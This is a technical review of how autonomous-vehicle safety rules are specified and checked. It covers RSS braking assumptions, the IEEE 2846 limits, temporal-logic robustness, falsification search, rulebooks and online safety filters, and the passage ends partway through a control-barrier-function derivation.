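Real cars differ in how hard they can brake. In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, Weast compared six models using published stopping distances. Their maximum braking ranged from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, so all six exceed the 8 m/s² in the example. With the other values unchanged, the ego vehicle would need a gap of 42.2 m behind the Civic and 55.5 m behind the Porsche. It could try to identify the model ahead, but it cannot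 detect whether the owner has fitted better brakes or tyres.

The argument for assuming a braking limit below what the best cars can do is that drivers seldom brake as hard as their cars allow. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that people following a car expect it to brake as a human driver would, not as hard as a race car could. It describes the RSS parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance" between safety and usefulness, which developers can adjust for where the vehicle will drive. Setting the limit this way is sensible for a fleet, but it means accepting some crashes that a higher limit would have prevented.

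Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for the company's open-source RSS software, shows how quickly cautious assumptions make the rule impractical. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 2 s and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the required gap is about 40 m. If the car may also accelerate at 4 m/s² while responding, the gap doubles to about 80 m. German drivers customarily leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 25 m at 50 km/h. Intel concluded that the parameters might need adjusting "to allow reasonable driving" and suggested starting with a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 3.5 m/s² and the same two braking rates for the ego vehicle. In the 25 m/s example, those values give a gap of 89 m, more than double the original.

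### Gaps that invite other drivers in

Other drivers are also more likely to move into a large gap. The ego vehicle then has to drop back to restore its distance, which opens a new gap for the next driver. For this reason, some people have argued that an automated vehicle is safer if it deliberately follows too closely.

Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, tested the argument on camera recordings of 2,442 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and 6,101 on US Highway 101, all from June 2005. They left every recorded movement unchanged and asked how often each vehicle would have been too close to the one in front if it had been automated. They assumed a reaction time of 2 s for human drivers and 0.3 s for automated vehicles. Their percentages exclude vehicles more than five times the safe distance behind the one in front.

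| Share of cases with an unsafe gap | Human, boulevard | Automated, boulevard | Human, highway | Automated, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following in lane | 51.6% | 3.3% | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| Just after another vehicle merges in front | 48.3% | 10.6% | 78.6% | 14.1% |

Researchers concluded that automated vehicles could keep a safe distance and still fit into existing traffic. They also found that a fair number of drivers merged into gaps that were already unsafe by human standards, so following the vehicle ahead more closely would not reliably prevent drivers from cutting in.

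The result depends heavily on Althoff and Lösch's assumption that both vehicles brake at 8 m/s², which makes the two braking distances cancel when the speeds are equal. At 25 m/s, the safe gap is only 7.5 m. RSS with the example's parameters requires more than five times that, because it assumes that the ego vehicle brakes less hard than the car in front. Their study shows that a fast response removes most of the problem when both vehicles can brake equally hard, but it doesn't show that a 41 m gap would stay open in rush-hour traffic.

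The recordings also predate any automated cars that drivers could learn to exploit. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models drivers who have learned to do so. A driver considering a cut-in weighs the speed to be gained against the risk of a collision. That risk is serious in front of a human driver, who may refuse to give way, but almost disappears in front of an automated car that always brakes to restore its distance. Drivers will therefore accept a range of gap sizes in front of automated cars that they would refuse in front of human drivers. When Song added these decisions to a model that treats traffic as a fluid, the extra cut-ins set off jams and reduced road capacity. The effect was worst when automated cars made up about 45 per cent of traffic, because exploitable encounters were then most frequent.

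Drivers in Song's model know for certain which cars are automated and that those cars will yield, so the model probably overstates the effect. Still, it shows a loss of capacity that a calculation from gap lengths alone would miss, because the loss comes from how people respond to the rule.

### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

IEEE Standard 2846 specifies which quantities developers need to set limits for. Under its test of what is reasonably foreseeable, they don't have to allow for a front car that stops instantly from 90 km/h without hitting anything, because that is technically impossible. Braking at 12 m/s² is possible in a sports car, so whether developers must allow for it depends on how often drivers brake that hard.

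IEEE's overview of the draft from January 2022 includes these limits:

| Situation | Limits to assume about the other road user |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle follows someone | Maximum braking |
| It drives beside someone | Maximum sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time |
| It has someone behind it as well as ahead | For the one behind: maximum acceleration, minimum braking and maximum response time |
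| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses | Maximum speed and response time, among others |
| Someone approaches head-on | Maximum acceleration and minimum braking, among others |
| A junction has hidden road users | Maximum acceleration, both forwards and sideways, among others |

The standard gives each limit as a symbol without setting its value. The overview gives no explicit reason, but it is probably because no single value would suit every place. The working group expected safety models to allow for regional differences in behaviour and designed its situations to fit different ODDs. It also reviewed 30 technical documents on how people and vehicles move, noting the country, road type and weather for each, and found gaps in the evidence for some regions and road users. Two developers can therefore both follow the standard even if one uses a front-car limit of 8 m/s² and the other uses 12 m/s².

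IEEE still lists the 2022 edition as active. An approved amendment, 2846a-2025, adds situations and road users, but the working group's page lists it as pending publication. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, addresses the numerical values that the standard leaves out. It describes how to find foreseeable values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops, and validate them by checking how the safety model behaves with them. Because it is a recommended practice, it gives developers a method but lets them choose the values.

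### Fitting the values to recorded traffic

One way to choose values for these assumptions is to study how people drive. In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021) treated the choice as an optimization problem and fitted the RSS parameters to recorded driving in Los Angeles. They used both ordinary and dangerous episodes so that the method would not depend on having many recorded crashes, which are rare. The Institute of Automated Mobility in Arizona has a similar aim in its project *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, which uses existing US datasets to find representative values.

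*SafeCast* (2025) describes a system for predicting the motion of other road users. The system estimates each road user's acceleration and braking limits from their recent movements, so the limits can reflect the weather, the vehicle and the driver's style. However, a few seconds of gentle braking are very weak evidence of how hard a driver would brake if a child stepped into the road.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to learn safe distances from normal traffic. Ahn and Kim, in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, trained a neural network on drone recordings of German motorways and searched for a simple formula that matched the relationships it had learned. The resulting distances were much shorter than those from RSS. For two cars at a steady 25 m/s, their formula gives 13.5 m, about half a second of travel. They took this as evidence that RSS distances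 are longer than safety requires. But the recordings contained no accidents, so a gap that would be fatal in an emergency stop appears safe in them. UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, a study by the German insurers' accident researchers, began partly because the number of accidents caused by insufficient distance had risen on German motorways.

Ahn and Kim report that most studies simulating RSS in place of a human driver found it safe but harmful to traffic flow, including a 2019 study in which Mattas and colleagues applied it to adaptive cruise control. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tried to recover some of the lost efficiency. They took 6,146 car-following episodes, 223 of them near crashes, from a study of everyday driving in Shanghai. They then put the original RSS distance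 and a modified version into two standard car-following controllers. The modified version replaced the assumed maximum acceleration with the car's acceleration at the previous time step, if positive, and added a small gap for when the cars are stationary.

The modified version drove faster on average, with smaller gaps and more comfortable acceleration. RSS reduced the severity of at least 80 per cent of the near crashes. For most of them, the modified version improved greatly on the human drivers, raising the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 s to 4.08 s with one controller and from 1.53 s to 3.44 s with the other.

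Crisafulli and colleagues' proof for a rear car whose acceleration is known gives the modification some theoretical support. Intel considered the same shortcut for its software but rejected it because the software would have to account for every acceleration, including unintended ones such as rolling down a slope. Also, if RSS became law, the full distance might be required regardless of the car's planned motion.

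### Ice, slopes, trucks and pedestrians

Bad weather can shorten the gap that the formula requires. If rain limits both cars in the example to braking at 4 m/s², the required gap falls from 41.3 m to 19.1 m, because the front car also needs a longer distance to stop. The danger comes from a difference in grip. If the front car can still brake at 8 m/s² but the ego vehicle can manage only 4 m/s², the gap rises to 58.2 m. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a front car braking on tyre tracks cleared of snow while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice. A developer who assumes weaker braking ahead whenever it rains is also assuming that both cars have the same grip.

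They calculated gaps at 25 m/s for many combinations of braking assumptions, with a response time of 0.5 s. When they assumed the ego vehicle would brake at no less than 0.05 g (about 0.5 m/s²) and set no upper limit on the front car's braking, the gap was 727 m. When they assumed at least 0.6 g for the ego vehicle and at most 1 g for the front car, it was 40.5 m. Using the worst-case assumptions in all conditions would therefore require a gap of more than half a kilometre at this speed, even on a dry summer day.

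Their solution is to divide the ODD into small segments, called micro-ODDs, each with its own limits on braking and other conditions. Engineers can prove that the vehicle is safe within each segment and test the worst case physically. The vehicle then selects the segment that matches its surroundings, and it can switch early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. This moves the uncertainty to whether the vehicle has picked the right segment, which is easier to examine than uncertainty in every term of the formula. Neither approach protects against an undetected patch of ice.

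Slopes have a smaller effect. A 6 per cent downhill gradient reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s², which lengthens the gap in the example from 41.3 m to 47.3 m. If the front car has already reached level ground, the ego vehicle needs 50.5 m.

Heavy trucks cause different problems depending on whether they are following or in front. With guaranteed braking of 3 m/s², an automated truck would need to follow 86 m behind in the example, a gap that several cars could enter. When the truck is in front, a short gap based on its weak brakes may be unsafe, because the original formula can miss a collision during braking in this case and because a truck that hits something stops far more abruptly than its brakes could stop it.

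Plausible values for pedestrian speed vary widely. The IEEE working group's review found average speeds of about 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crossings, and maximums of 4.6 m/s for people crossing a junction illegally and 12.4 m/s for runners, which is roughly the top speed of a world-record sprinter. The choice of value matters. A car 5 m long travelling at 10 m/s needs 17.35 m to stop. If a pedestrian standing 4 m to the side of its path can move at no more than 1.5 m/s, the car can always either stop in time or get past first. If the pedestrian can move at 4.6 m/s, there is a stretch of nearly 14 m in which the car can do neither. A developer who assumed the higher speed for everyone on the pavement would have to slow the car almost everywhere.

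Drivers choose their assumptions by looking at the street around them. Weast observes that people are likely to walk and play in the road where there are no pavements, and that pavements allow higher speeds by keeping people away from traffic. Koopman and colleagues would build such judgements into the choice of micro-ODD. The vehicle would expect few children at midnight and more when some are nearby, and it would slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street. They left the mathematics of switching between micro-ODDs to future work.

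### Tuning the parameters until the vehicle passes

A developer whose vehicle keeps failing the distance check can change the vehicle or, much more easily, the assumptions behind the check. Intel's suggested sideways limits show how easily a developer can do the latter even in good faith. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane has 0.5 m on each side. Intel needed cars in neighbouring lanes to be able to pass each other, so it looked for values that fit this space. A car that accelerates sideways at 0.2 m/s² for a response time of 2 s and then brakes at 0.8 m/s² drifts exactly 0.5 m. These values make ordinary roads usable, but they come from the width of the lane and not from measurements of how far drivers swerve.

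Defenders of RSS reply that its parameters are few and open to inspection, so a regulator can set them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for this from the start. They would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and for robotic and human drivers, since a robotic car usually responds faster and can brake more effectively. Intel also kept its values adjustable and described them as open to regulation. This partly answers the objection, because a regulator can compare two developers' braking assumptions much more easily than two neural networks.

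Fixing one value is not enough, because a developer can change another. Germany already lets automated vehicles assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², a limit that three of Weast's six cars can exceed. With that limit, the required gap in the example is 49.1 m. If a developer then claims guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² instead of 5, the gap falls to 37.8 m, which is shorter than under the original, more lenient limit. A regulator can test the ego vehicle's braking and response time, on worn tyres as well as new ones. The limit for other drivers is partly a judgement about risk, because recordings can show how often people brake harder than 10 m/s², but someone still has to decide how often is acceptable.

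## Writing the property so that a computer can check it

After choosing the parameters, a developer must still translate the specification from English into a formula that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any recorded drive. Small words can make this difficult. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) starts with "never cause a collision in traffic". It first drops "cause", so that the rule forbids being in any collision, and then adds a time limit, because every recording ends. The resulting rule is easy to check, but an ego vehicle that is hit while stationary now violates it.

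### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. The simplest statement compares a quantity with a number, such as "gap − d_min ≥ 0". Larger statements combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and place them in time with "always", "eventually" and "until". Each time operator can include an interval in seconds. *TR2MTL* (2024) points out that linear temporal logic, an older notation, can put events in order but cannot express how long they take. It therefore cannot express a rule that allows half a second to respond.

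The distance rule is short:

*always (gap ≥ d_min)*

The checker recalculates d_min at every reading as the speeds change. This formula is strict. A car that responds exactly as RSS prescribes can still violate it, because hard braking by the front car is enough to make the gap too short. A second formula covers the ego vehicle's own conduct:

*always (if the gap becomes unsafe, then eventually, within ρ seconds: (braking ≥ a_min,brake) until (gap ≥ d_min or speed = 0))*

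The innermost part describes braking that continues until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. "Eventually, within ρ seconds" gives the car its response time before it must start braking. "Always" applies the whole requirement to every dangerous episode in the drive.

This formula still allows a car that has stopped to set off again while the gap is unsafe, which RSS forbids. It also counts as violated if the recording ends while the car is still braking, because "until" requires one of its two end conditions to occur. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) avoids the second problem with a related operator, "release", which requires braking up to the moment the gap becomes safe but doesn't require that moment to arrive. The paper also limits acceleration during the response time and adds clauses for drives that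 begin in a dangerous situation, where the gap never "becomes" unsafe.

### The robustness value

A checker can return more than true or false. The robustness value is a number that is positive if the drive satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. The checker builds it up from the smallest parts of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
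| quantity ≥ 0 | The quantity itself |
| not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| always A | The smallest value of A during the interval |
| eventually A | The largest value of A during the interval |

For "A until B", the checker goes through each moment at which B might be satisfied and calculates the smaller of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value before it. The largest of these results is the value of "A until B".

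Suppose the required gap stays at 41.3 m and three readings give gaps of 45, 42 and 40.5 m. The margins are 3.7, 0.7 and −0.8 m. The robustness value of "always (gap ≥ 41.3)" is the smallest margin, −0.8 m, so the drive violates the rule. The value of "eventually (gap ≥ 41.3)" is the largest, 3.7 m, so the drive satisfies it. Without the third reading, the value for "always" would be 0.7 m, and an error of up to 0.7 m in either measured gap would not change the verdict. If the value were exactly zero, the smallest error could change the verdict.

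### Measuring the distance between two cars

The formulas treat the gap between two solid objects as a single number, but someone has to decide how to measure it. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) notes that an inaccurate value at this level carries through to the value of the whole formula.

The simplest method is to measure the distance between two points. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives the example rule that two cars' positions must always be at least 2.0 m apart. If those positions are the cars' centres, two cars 4.5 m long can satisfy the rule while overlapping by 2.5 m.

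Drawing a circle around each car prevents this but wastes space. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the circle needs a radius of 2.42 m. The table compares the circle method with two that treat the cars as rectangles. Signed distance is the shortest gap between the rectangles when they are apart, and the negative of the overlap depth when they overlap.

| Position of the other car | Between centres | Between circles | Largest gap along the ego vehicle's axes | Signed distance |
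|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly ahead, overlapping | 4.0 m | −0.85 m | −0.5 m | −0.5 m |
| Alongside, in a 3.5 m lane | 3.5 m | −1.35 m | 1.7 m | 1.7 m |
| Alongside, turned by 10° | 3.5 m | −1.35 m | 1.32 m | 1.32 m |
| 6 m ahead and 3 m to the left | 6.7 m | 1.86 m | 1.5 m | 1.92 m |

With the circles, any two cars driving side by side count as colliding. Ellipses fit better, but the distance between two ellipses is harder to calculate, and they still don't match a car's corners. According to *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026), such approximations leave a car less sideways room in a narrow lane than it really has, which can reduce traffic flow or leave vehicles stuck.

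The method in the fourth column uses the separating axis theorem, which states that two convex shapes are apart if, and only if, their shadows on some straight line do not overlap. Along the ego vehicle's length, and again along its width, the checker takes the distance between the two centres and subtracts half of each car's shadow. For a car of length L and width W turned by an angle ψ, half the sideways shadow is

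(L/2)|sin ψ| + (W/2)|cos ψ|.

This is 0.9 m when the cars are parallel and 1.28 m when one has turned by 10°, so the third row has 0.38 m less clearance even though the centres have not moved. The margin is the larger of the two results. Chang and Ahmed (2026) proved in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* that this margin never exceeds the true signed distance. It can be too small, as in the last row, but this only makes the car more cautious.

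In *Learning-Based Control Barrier Function with Provably Safe Guarantees*, Xu and Alrifaee (2024) removed the error in the diagonal case by combining the two gaps with Pythagoras' theorem. In simulated overtaking and passing manoeuvres, their rectangle-based margin was 33.5 per cent less conservative than centre-to-centre distance. However, the calculation is more complex and switches abruptly between cases. Some controllers need a smooth function, so Xu and Alrifaee trained a neural network to approximate the calculation and allowed for the network's largest error.

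Any measure of this kind can stop being informative beyond some point. Ordinary distance is zero for every overlap, whether the cars have brushed mirrors or crushed each other. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) had the same problem when scoring cars that leave the road in *ScenicRules*, a set of driving tests with 19 formal rules. The area of the car that is off the road stops growing once the whole car has left it, so they added the square of the car's distance to the road to make a car in a distant field score worse than one on the verge.

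### Searching for scenarios that fail

Engineers use the robustness value to find situations in which a driving system breaks its specification, a process called falsification. The search program picks starting positions, speeds and movements for the other vehicles, runs a simulation and calculates the robustness value. It then changes the scenario to try to lower the value and runs the simulation again, repeating these steps until the value is negative or the search reaches its limit on time or simulations.

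The robustness value is useful because most drives pass, and it shows how close each one came to failing. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a rule that speed must stay below 120 for 30 seconds. A run that peaks at 60 and a run that peaks at 118 both pass, but their robustness values are 60 and 2, so the program can focus on the second, which came closer to breaking the rule. The program needs only the inputs and outputs of the simulation, so the method also works when a neural network does the driving. It cannot prove that a system is safe, because a search that finds no violation may have missed one, and no general algorithm can decide whether such a system always meets its specification.

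Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested a simulated car in ten-second drives on a straight three-lane motorway with two other vehicles that moved at random. They checked every drive against a rule with fixed minimum distances and against the RSS formulas. They first used random drives, then drives that a search program chose by minimising one of the two robustness values.

| | Random | Search guided by the distance rule | Search guided by RSS |
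|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | 1,000 | 1,000 | 350 |
| Violated the distance rule | 594 | 980 | 300 |
| Violated RSS | 229 | 594 | 58 |
| Violated only the distance rule | 384 | 406 | 243 |
| Violated only RSS | 19 | 20 | 1 |

In the 384 random drives that violated only the distance rule, another vehicle came too close but the ego vehicle responded as RSS requires. An engineer looking for faults in the ego vehicle can set these aside. The 19 that violated only RSS are more interesting, because the ego vehicle drove badly even though no other vehicle came too close. The checker can also trace each negative value to the part of the formula that produced it. Of the 229 RSS violations, 158 came from sideways movement, so the engineer might check the steering before the brakes.

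The search guided by distance worked very well, and even raised the share of drives that violated RSS from 23 per cent under random sampling to 59 per cent. The search guided by RSS itself produced violations in only 17 per cent of drives. This was a single run, and a program that looks for the worst violation does not necessarily find the most violations. But the RSS formulas also mix distances, speeds and accelerations, which can guide a search poorly.

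The counts are weak evidence of how safe the simulated car was, because Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose their parameters for demonstration. They assumed that the front car brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s² and required the ego vehicle to brake at 4 m/s² or more, which reverses the premise about braking on which the RSS formula depends.

Newer tools keep the same principle but change how the search proposes scenarios. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses language models to search, but still computes the robustness value with the standard rules of minimum and maximum. *Dynasto* (2026) trains a simulated opponent to provoke failures and rewards it only for failures that meet validity criteria, which are also written in temporal logic.

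### What a single number hides

The value of "always" is the value at the single worst moment, regardless of how long the violation lasts. A car that is 0.7 m too close for a whole minute scores −0.7, so it ranks as safer than a car that is 0.8 m too close for a tenth of a second, which scores −0.8.

A plain average would be worse. In the example with three readings, the average margin is 1.2 m, which hides the violation. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) describes a measure that accounts for every violating stretch. On a simulated automatic transmission, a search that minimised this measure found a more severe violation than one that used the ordinary value, though each evaluation took 0.41 ms instead of 0.34 ms. The choice of measure made little difference for the clearance rules in *ScenicRules*. When Chang and colleagues added up all the shortfalls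 in a drive instead of taking the largest, they changed their preference between two drives in only six comparisons.

The ordinary value also ignores how close a car came to missing a deadline. With a response time of 0.5 s, a car that starts to brake after 0.1 s and one that starts after 0.45 s can get the same value, because the value measures how hard they braked. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) calls this kind of value a vertical margin and builds on earlier work that also measures margins in time.

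The choice of units is a more awkward problem, because it can change which part of the rule guides the search. The rule "if the gap is unsafe, brake at a_min,brake or harder" means the same as "the gap is safe or the car is braking hard enough", so its value is the larger of two margins. If the gap is 10 m too short and the braking is 0.5 m/s² too weak, the value is −0.5. If the engineer records acceleration in cm/s² instead, the braking margin becomes −50 and the value becomes −10. The verdict is the same, since the sign doesn't depend on the units, but the search program now responds only to the gap instead of only to the braking.

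Zhang and colleagues describe this as a widely recognized problem. In their example, a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The margin for engine speed can run into the thousands and the margin for car speed only into the tens, so one hides the other. Their program avoids this by never comparing the two. At each step it chooses one part of the formula to work on, favouring the part where earlier steps made the most progress relative to that part's own scale. With this method, changing the units made almost no difference to the results.

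A search that follows low values towards danger can also keep finding the same types of crash, because the values don't measure whether a danger is new. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compared its own method with AV-Fuzzer, a tool that looks for scenarios in which vehicles come close to each other. The two found similar numbers of collisions, but AV-Fuzzer's fell into 5 types and the new method's into 11.

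### Turning traffic law into formulas

Besides avoiding collisions, an autonomous vehicle must obey traffic law, which is hard to formalize because legislators wrote it for people. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules fuzzy and poorly defined. They translated a set of rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic and evaluated the result on recorded traffic.

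In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) identified 60 relevant provisions in China's road traffic regulations and could express 57 of them in a language based on STL. One of the three they could not express requires drivers to obey ferry staff. They could test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings.

Translating the law into a formula involved many small decisions. Under Article 38, a car that has crossed the stop line when the light turns yellow may continue. The formula requires a car at the line to be moving faster than 0.5 km/h at some point in the next two time steps. Article 38 gives no such numbers, and it allows the car to continue without requiring it to. Under the formula, a car that hesitates at the line therefore counts as breaking the law.

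Sun and colleagues then searched for violations by two versions of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects, so perception errors could not cause violations. Apollo violated 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the test cases led to accidents. Some violations were dangerous, such as rushing a yellow light, while others were merely inefficient, such as waiting at a green light. The newer version, which used deep learning to make decisions, drove more aggressively and had 96 accidents, compared with 77 for the older one.

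Guiding the search with the robustness value helped only modestly here. The formulas allowed 82 kinds of violation. Across three scenarios and both versions, the guided search found an average of 16 to 25 kinds in runs of 420 tests. Random generation found 0.75 to 4.75 fewer on average.

### When rules conflict

A car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The specification requires 1.5 m of clearance from cyclists and forbids crossing the line. If the car stays in its lane, it passes with 1.0 m of clearance, which is 0.5 m too little. If it crosses the line by 0.6 m, it passes with 1.6 m. Joining the two rules with "and" gives a robustness value of −0.5 for staying in the lane and −0.6 for crossing the line. Passing too close to the cyclist therefore scores higher, because a metre of missing clearance counts the same as a metre over the line.

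Waiting behind the cyclist would satisfy both rules, but sometimes there is no time to wait. Chang and colleagues describe a scooter rider who fell from a cycle lane into the path of a Waymo vehicle. The vehicle avoided the rider by swerving into the lane to its left, almost into oncoming traffic.

One solution is a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines drive x as at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. If clearance from cyclists ranks above the rule against crossing the solid line, crossing is better than staying in the lane. Crossing violates the line rule more but the clearance rule less, and no rule above clearance favours staying. The units no longer matter, because the comparison never weighs metres of clearance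 against metres of line.

The order need not rank every pair of rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) allows two rules to be equal or to have no defined relation. Developers can therefore leave some priorities undecided, but a vehicle may then have to choose between two manoeuvres that the rulebook does not rank.

A search program requires a single number, so Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In their example with four rules, of which the lowest two are not ranked against each other, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A collision alone scores 8, more than the 6 for breaking all three other rules. The score depends on which rules the car broke but not on how badly it broke them.

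Somebody has to choose the order of the rules, and the 19 rules in *ScenicRules* have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. Chang and colleagues made the choice manageable by sorting the rules into groups and ranking the groups, with safety-critical rules first and rules about keeping to the road second. Still, no single order suits every situation. An ambulance on an emergency call may need to put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes should give more weight to its distance from others.

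They compared their standard order with human judgements about pairs of drives in 92 scenarios, and it agreed with people 80.9 per cent of the time. Individual judges did only slightly better, typically agreeing with the overall human preference about 84 per cent of the time. Choosing the best order for each scenario raised agreement to 86 per cent, but that choice relied on the human answers, which a car on the road would not have. The wording of a rule also mattered. When they checked only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two percentage points.

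In one of the disagreements, several pedestrians walked up close to the ego vehicle. Because the standard order gave clearance strict priority over predictable driving, it favoured sudden evasive moves such as a lane change. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the shortfall in clearance themselves. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules should distinguish between violations the ego vehicle causes and those that others cause. The simple collision formula left out this question of cause.

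A priority order also applies only to the manoeuvres that are still available. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks safe distance above a ban on overtaking, and describes a car that starts to pass a long truck shortly before a no-overtaking sign. At first the sign is beyond the planner's range, and the car complies with every rule as far ahead as the planner looks. By the time the sign is in range, the car can no longer return to the right-hand lane, so it has to break the ban. The proposed planner learns to anticipate this and doesn't start overtaking when the sign is near.

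## Enforcing the margin while driving

A temporal-logic formula can show that a recorded drive broke a rule, but by then the car may have crashed. A safety filter applies the rule during the drive by testing each action the planner proposes before it reaches the brakes and steering. If an action fails the test, the filter substitutes another, usually some form of braking.

As in the RSS proofs, the action must cause no contact and must also leave the vehicle able to avoid a collision afterwards.

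### Why the filter does not need a trustworthy planner

If the vehicle starts with a working fallback, the filter ensures that it has one at every later step. A working fallback is a manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill, that avoids a collision under the stated assumptions. The filter accepts a proposed action only if a working fallback will still exist afterwards. If it rejects the action, the vehicle follows the fallback it already has, and the rest of that manoeuvre remains available at the next step.

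This argument holds however the planner chooses its actions, even if the planner is a neural network nobody can interpret or picks actions at random. Engineers have to trust the filter's code, its model of how the vehicle moves, its assumptions about other road users and the positions it receives from perception. The first three are much easier to inspect than a large network.

The argument covers only the property the filter tests. Even with a perfect collision filter, a planner can still take the wrong exit, block a junction or drive so inconsiderately that other drivers have to brake.

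Filters also differ in how they intervene. Xu and colleagues distinguish three methods. Masking limits the planner to verified actions, replacement swaps a rejected action for a verified one, and projection changes a rejected action to the closest safe one. If the planner chooses to accelerate when gentle braking would be enough, a replacement filter may brake fully, while a projection filter brakes gently.

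### Verifying against everywhere others could go

Developers cannot verify every traffic situation in advance because no two are quite alike. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that even grouping similar situations leaves too many to verify in practice, so they verify each planned trajectory while the vehicle is driving.

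The method uses reachable sets. A road user's reachable set contains every position that person or vehicle could occupy at a given time under stated limits on motion. For a car ahead travelling at 20 m/s, the limits might be braking at up to 8 m/s² and accelerating at up to 3 m/s².

| Time from now | Least distance travelled | Greatest distance travelled | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 m | 21.5 m | 5.5 m |
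| 2 s | 24 m | 46 m | 22 m |
| 3 s | 25 m | 73.5 m | 48.5 m |

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) counted a plan as safe if the space the automated vehicle might occupy never overlaps the space others might occupy. They demonstrated the check in test drives with a real vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

The table also shows the difficulty. After a few seconds the reachable sets cover most of the road, so a planner that needed approval for eight seconds of normal driving would rarely get it. The solution is to verify only the first part of the plan, followed by an emergency manoeuvre:

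1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The verifier computes the reachable sets of the other road users.
3. It looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off after the first short part of the plan and brings the vehicle to a safe stop outside all those sets.
4. If it finds one, the vehicle drives the first part of the plan and keeps the fail-safe trajectory in reserve.
5. If it finds none, the vehicle switches to the fail-safe trajectory from the previous round.

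Suppose the ego vehicle is also travelling at 20 m/s, and its planner wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next half-second. It would cover 10.25 m and reach 21 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² would then take another 36.75 m, for a total of 47 m. The car ahead might stop in 25 m, so the plan passes if the gap is at least 22 m. This equals the RSS distance for a response time of half a second, because the vehicle is committed to its action until the next check. With a check every tenth of a second and no other delays, a gap of about 11 m would be enough.

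*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety layer of this kind for existing motion planners. The layer aims for legal safety, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever others do within traffic rules. Traffic rules keep the reachable sets manageable, for example by excluding cars that drive far above the speed limit. They also limit the guarantee, since a driver who breaks the rules can be somewhere the verifier has excluded.

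Althoff said in the Technical University of Munich's announcement, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, that the layer had prevented accidents in simulations of everyday traffic without making the car drive any worse. That is encouraging, but the developers were assessing their own work in an environment they built.

### Control barrier functions

Reachable-set verification gives a plan a pass or a fail. A control barrier function can also say how hard the vehicle must brake. It is a function h of the vehicle's state that is non-negative when the state is safe, with a condition on the controls that keeps it so. In continuous time, a common form of the condition is

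dh/dt ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive number the designer chooses. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

For car following, a suitable h is the gap d minus the difference between the two braking distances, the same quantity that Crisafulli and colleagues used in their proof of RSS:

h = d − v_r² / (2 b_r) + v_f² / (2 b_f)

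Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b_r is the rear car's guaranteed braking, and b_f is the front car's maximum braking. As in RSS, b_r is smaller than b_f.

The gap changes at the rate v_f − v_r. If the rear car accelerates at a and the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rate of change of h simplifies to

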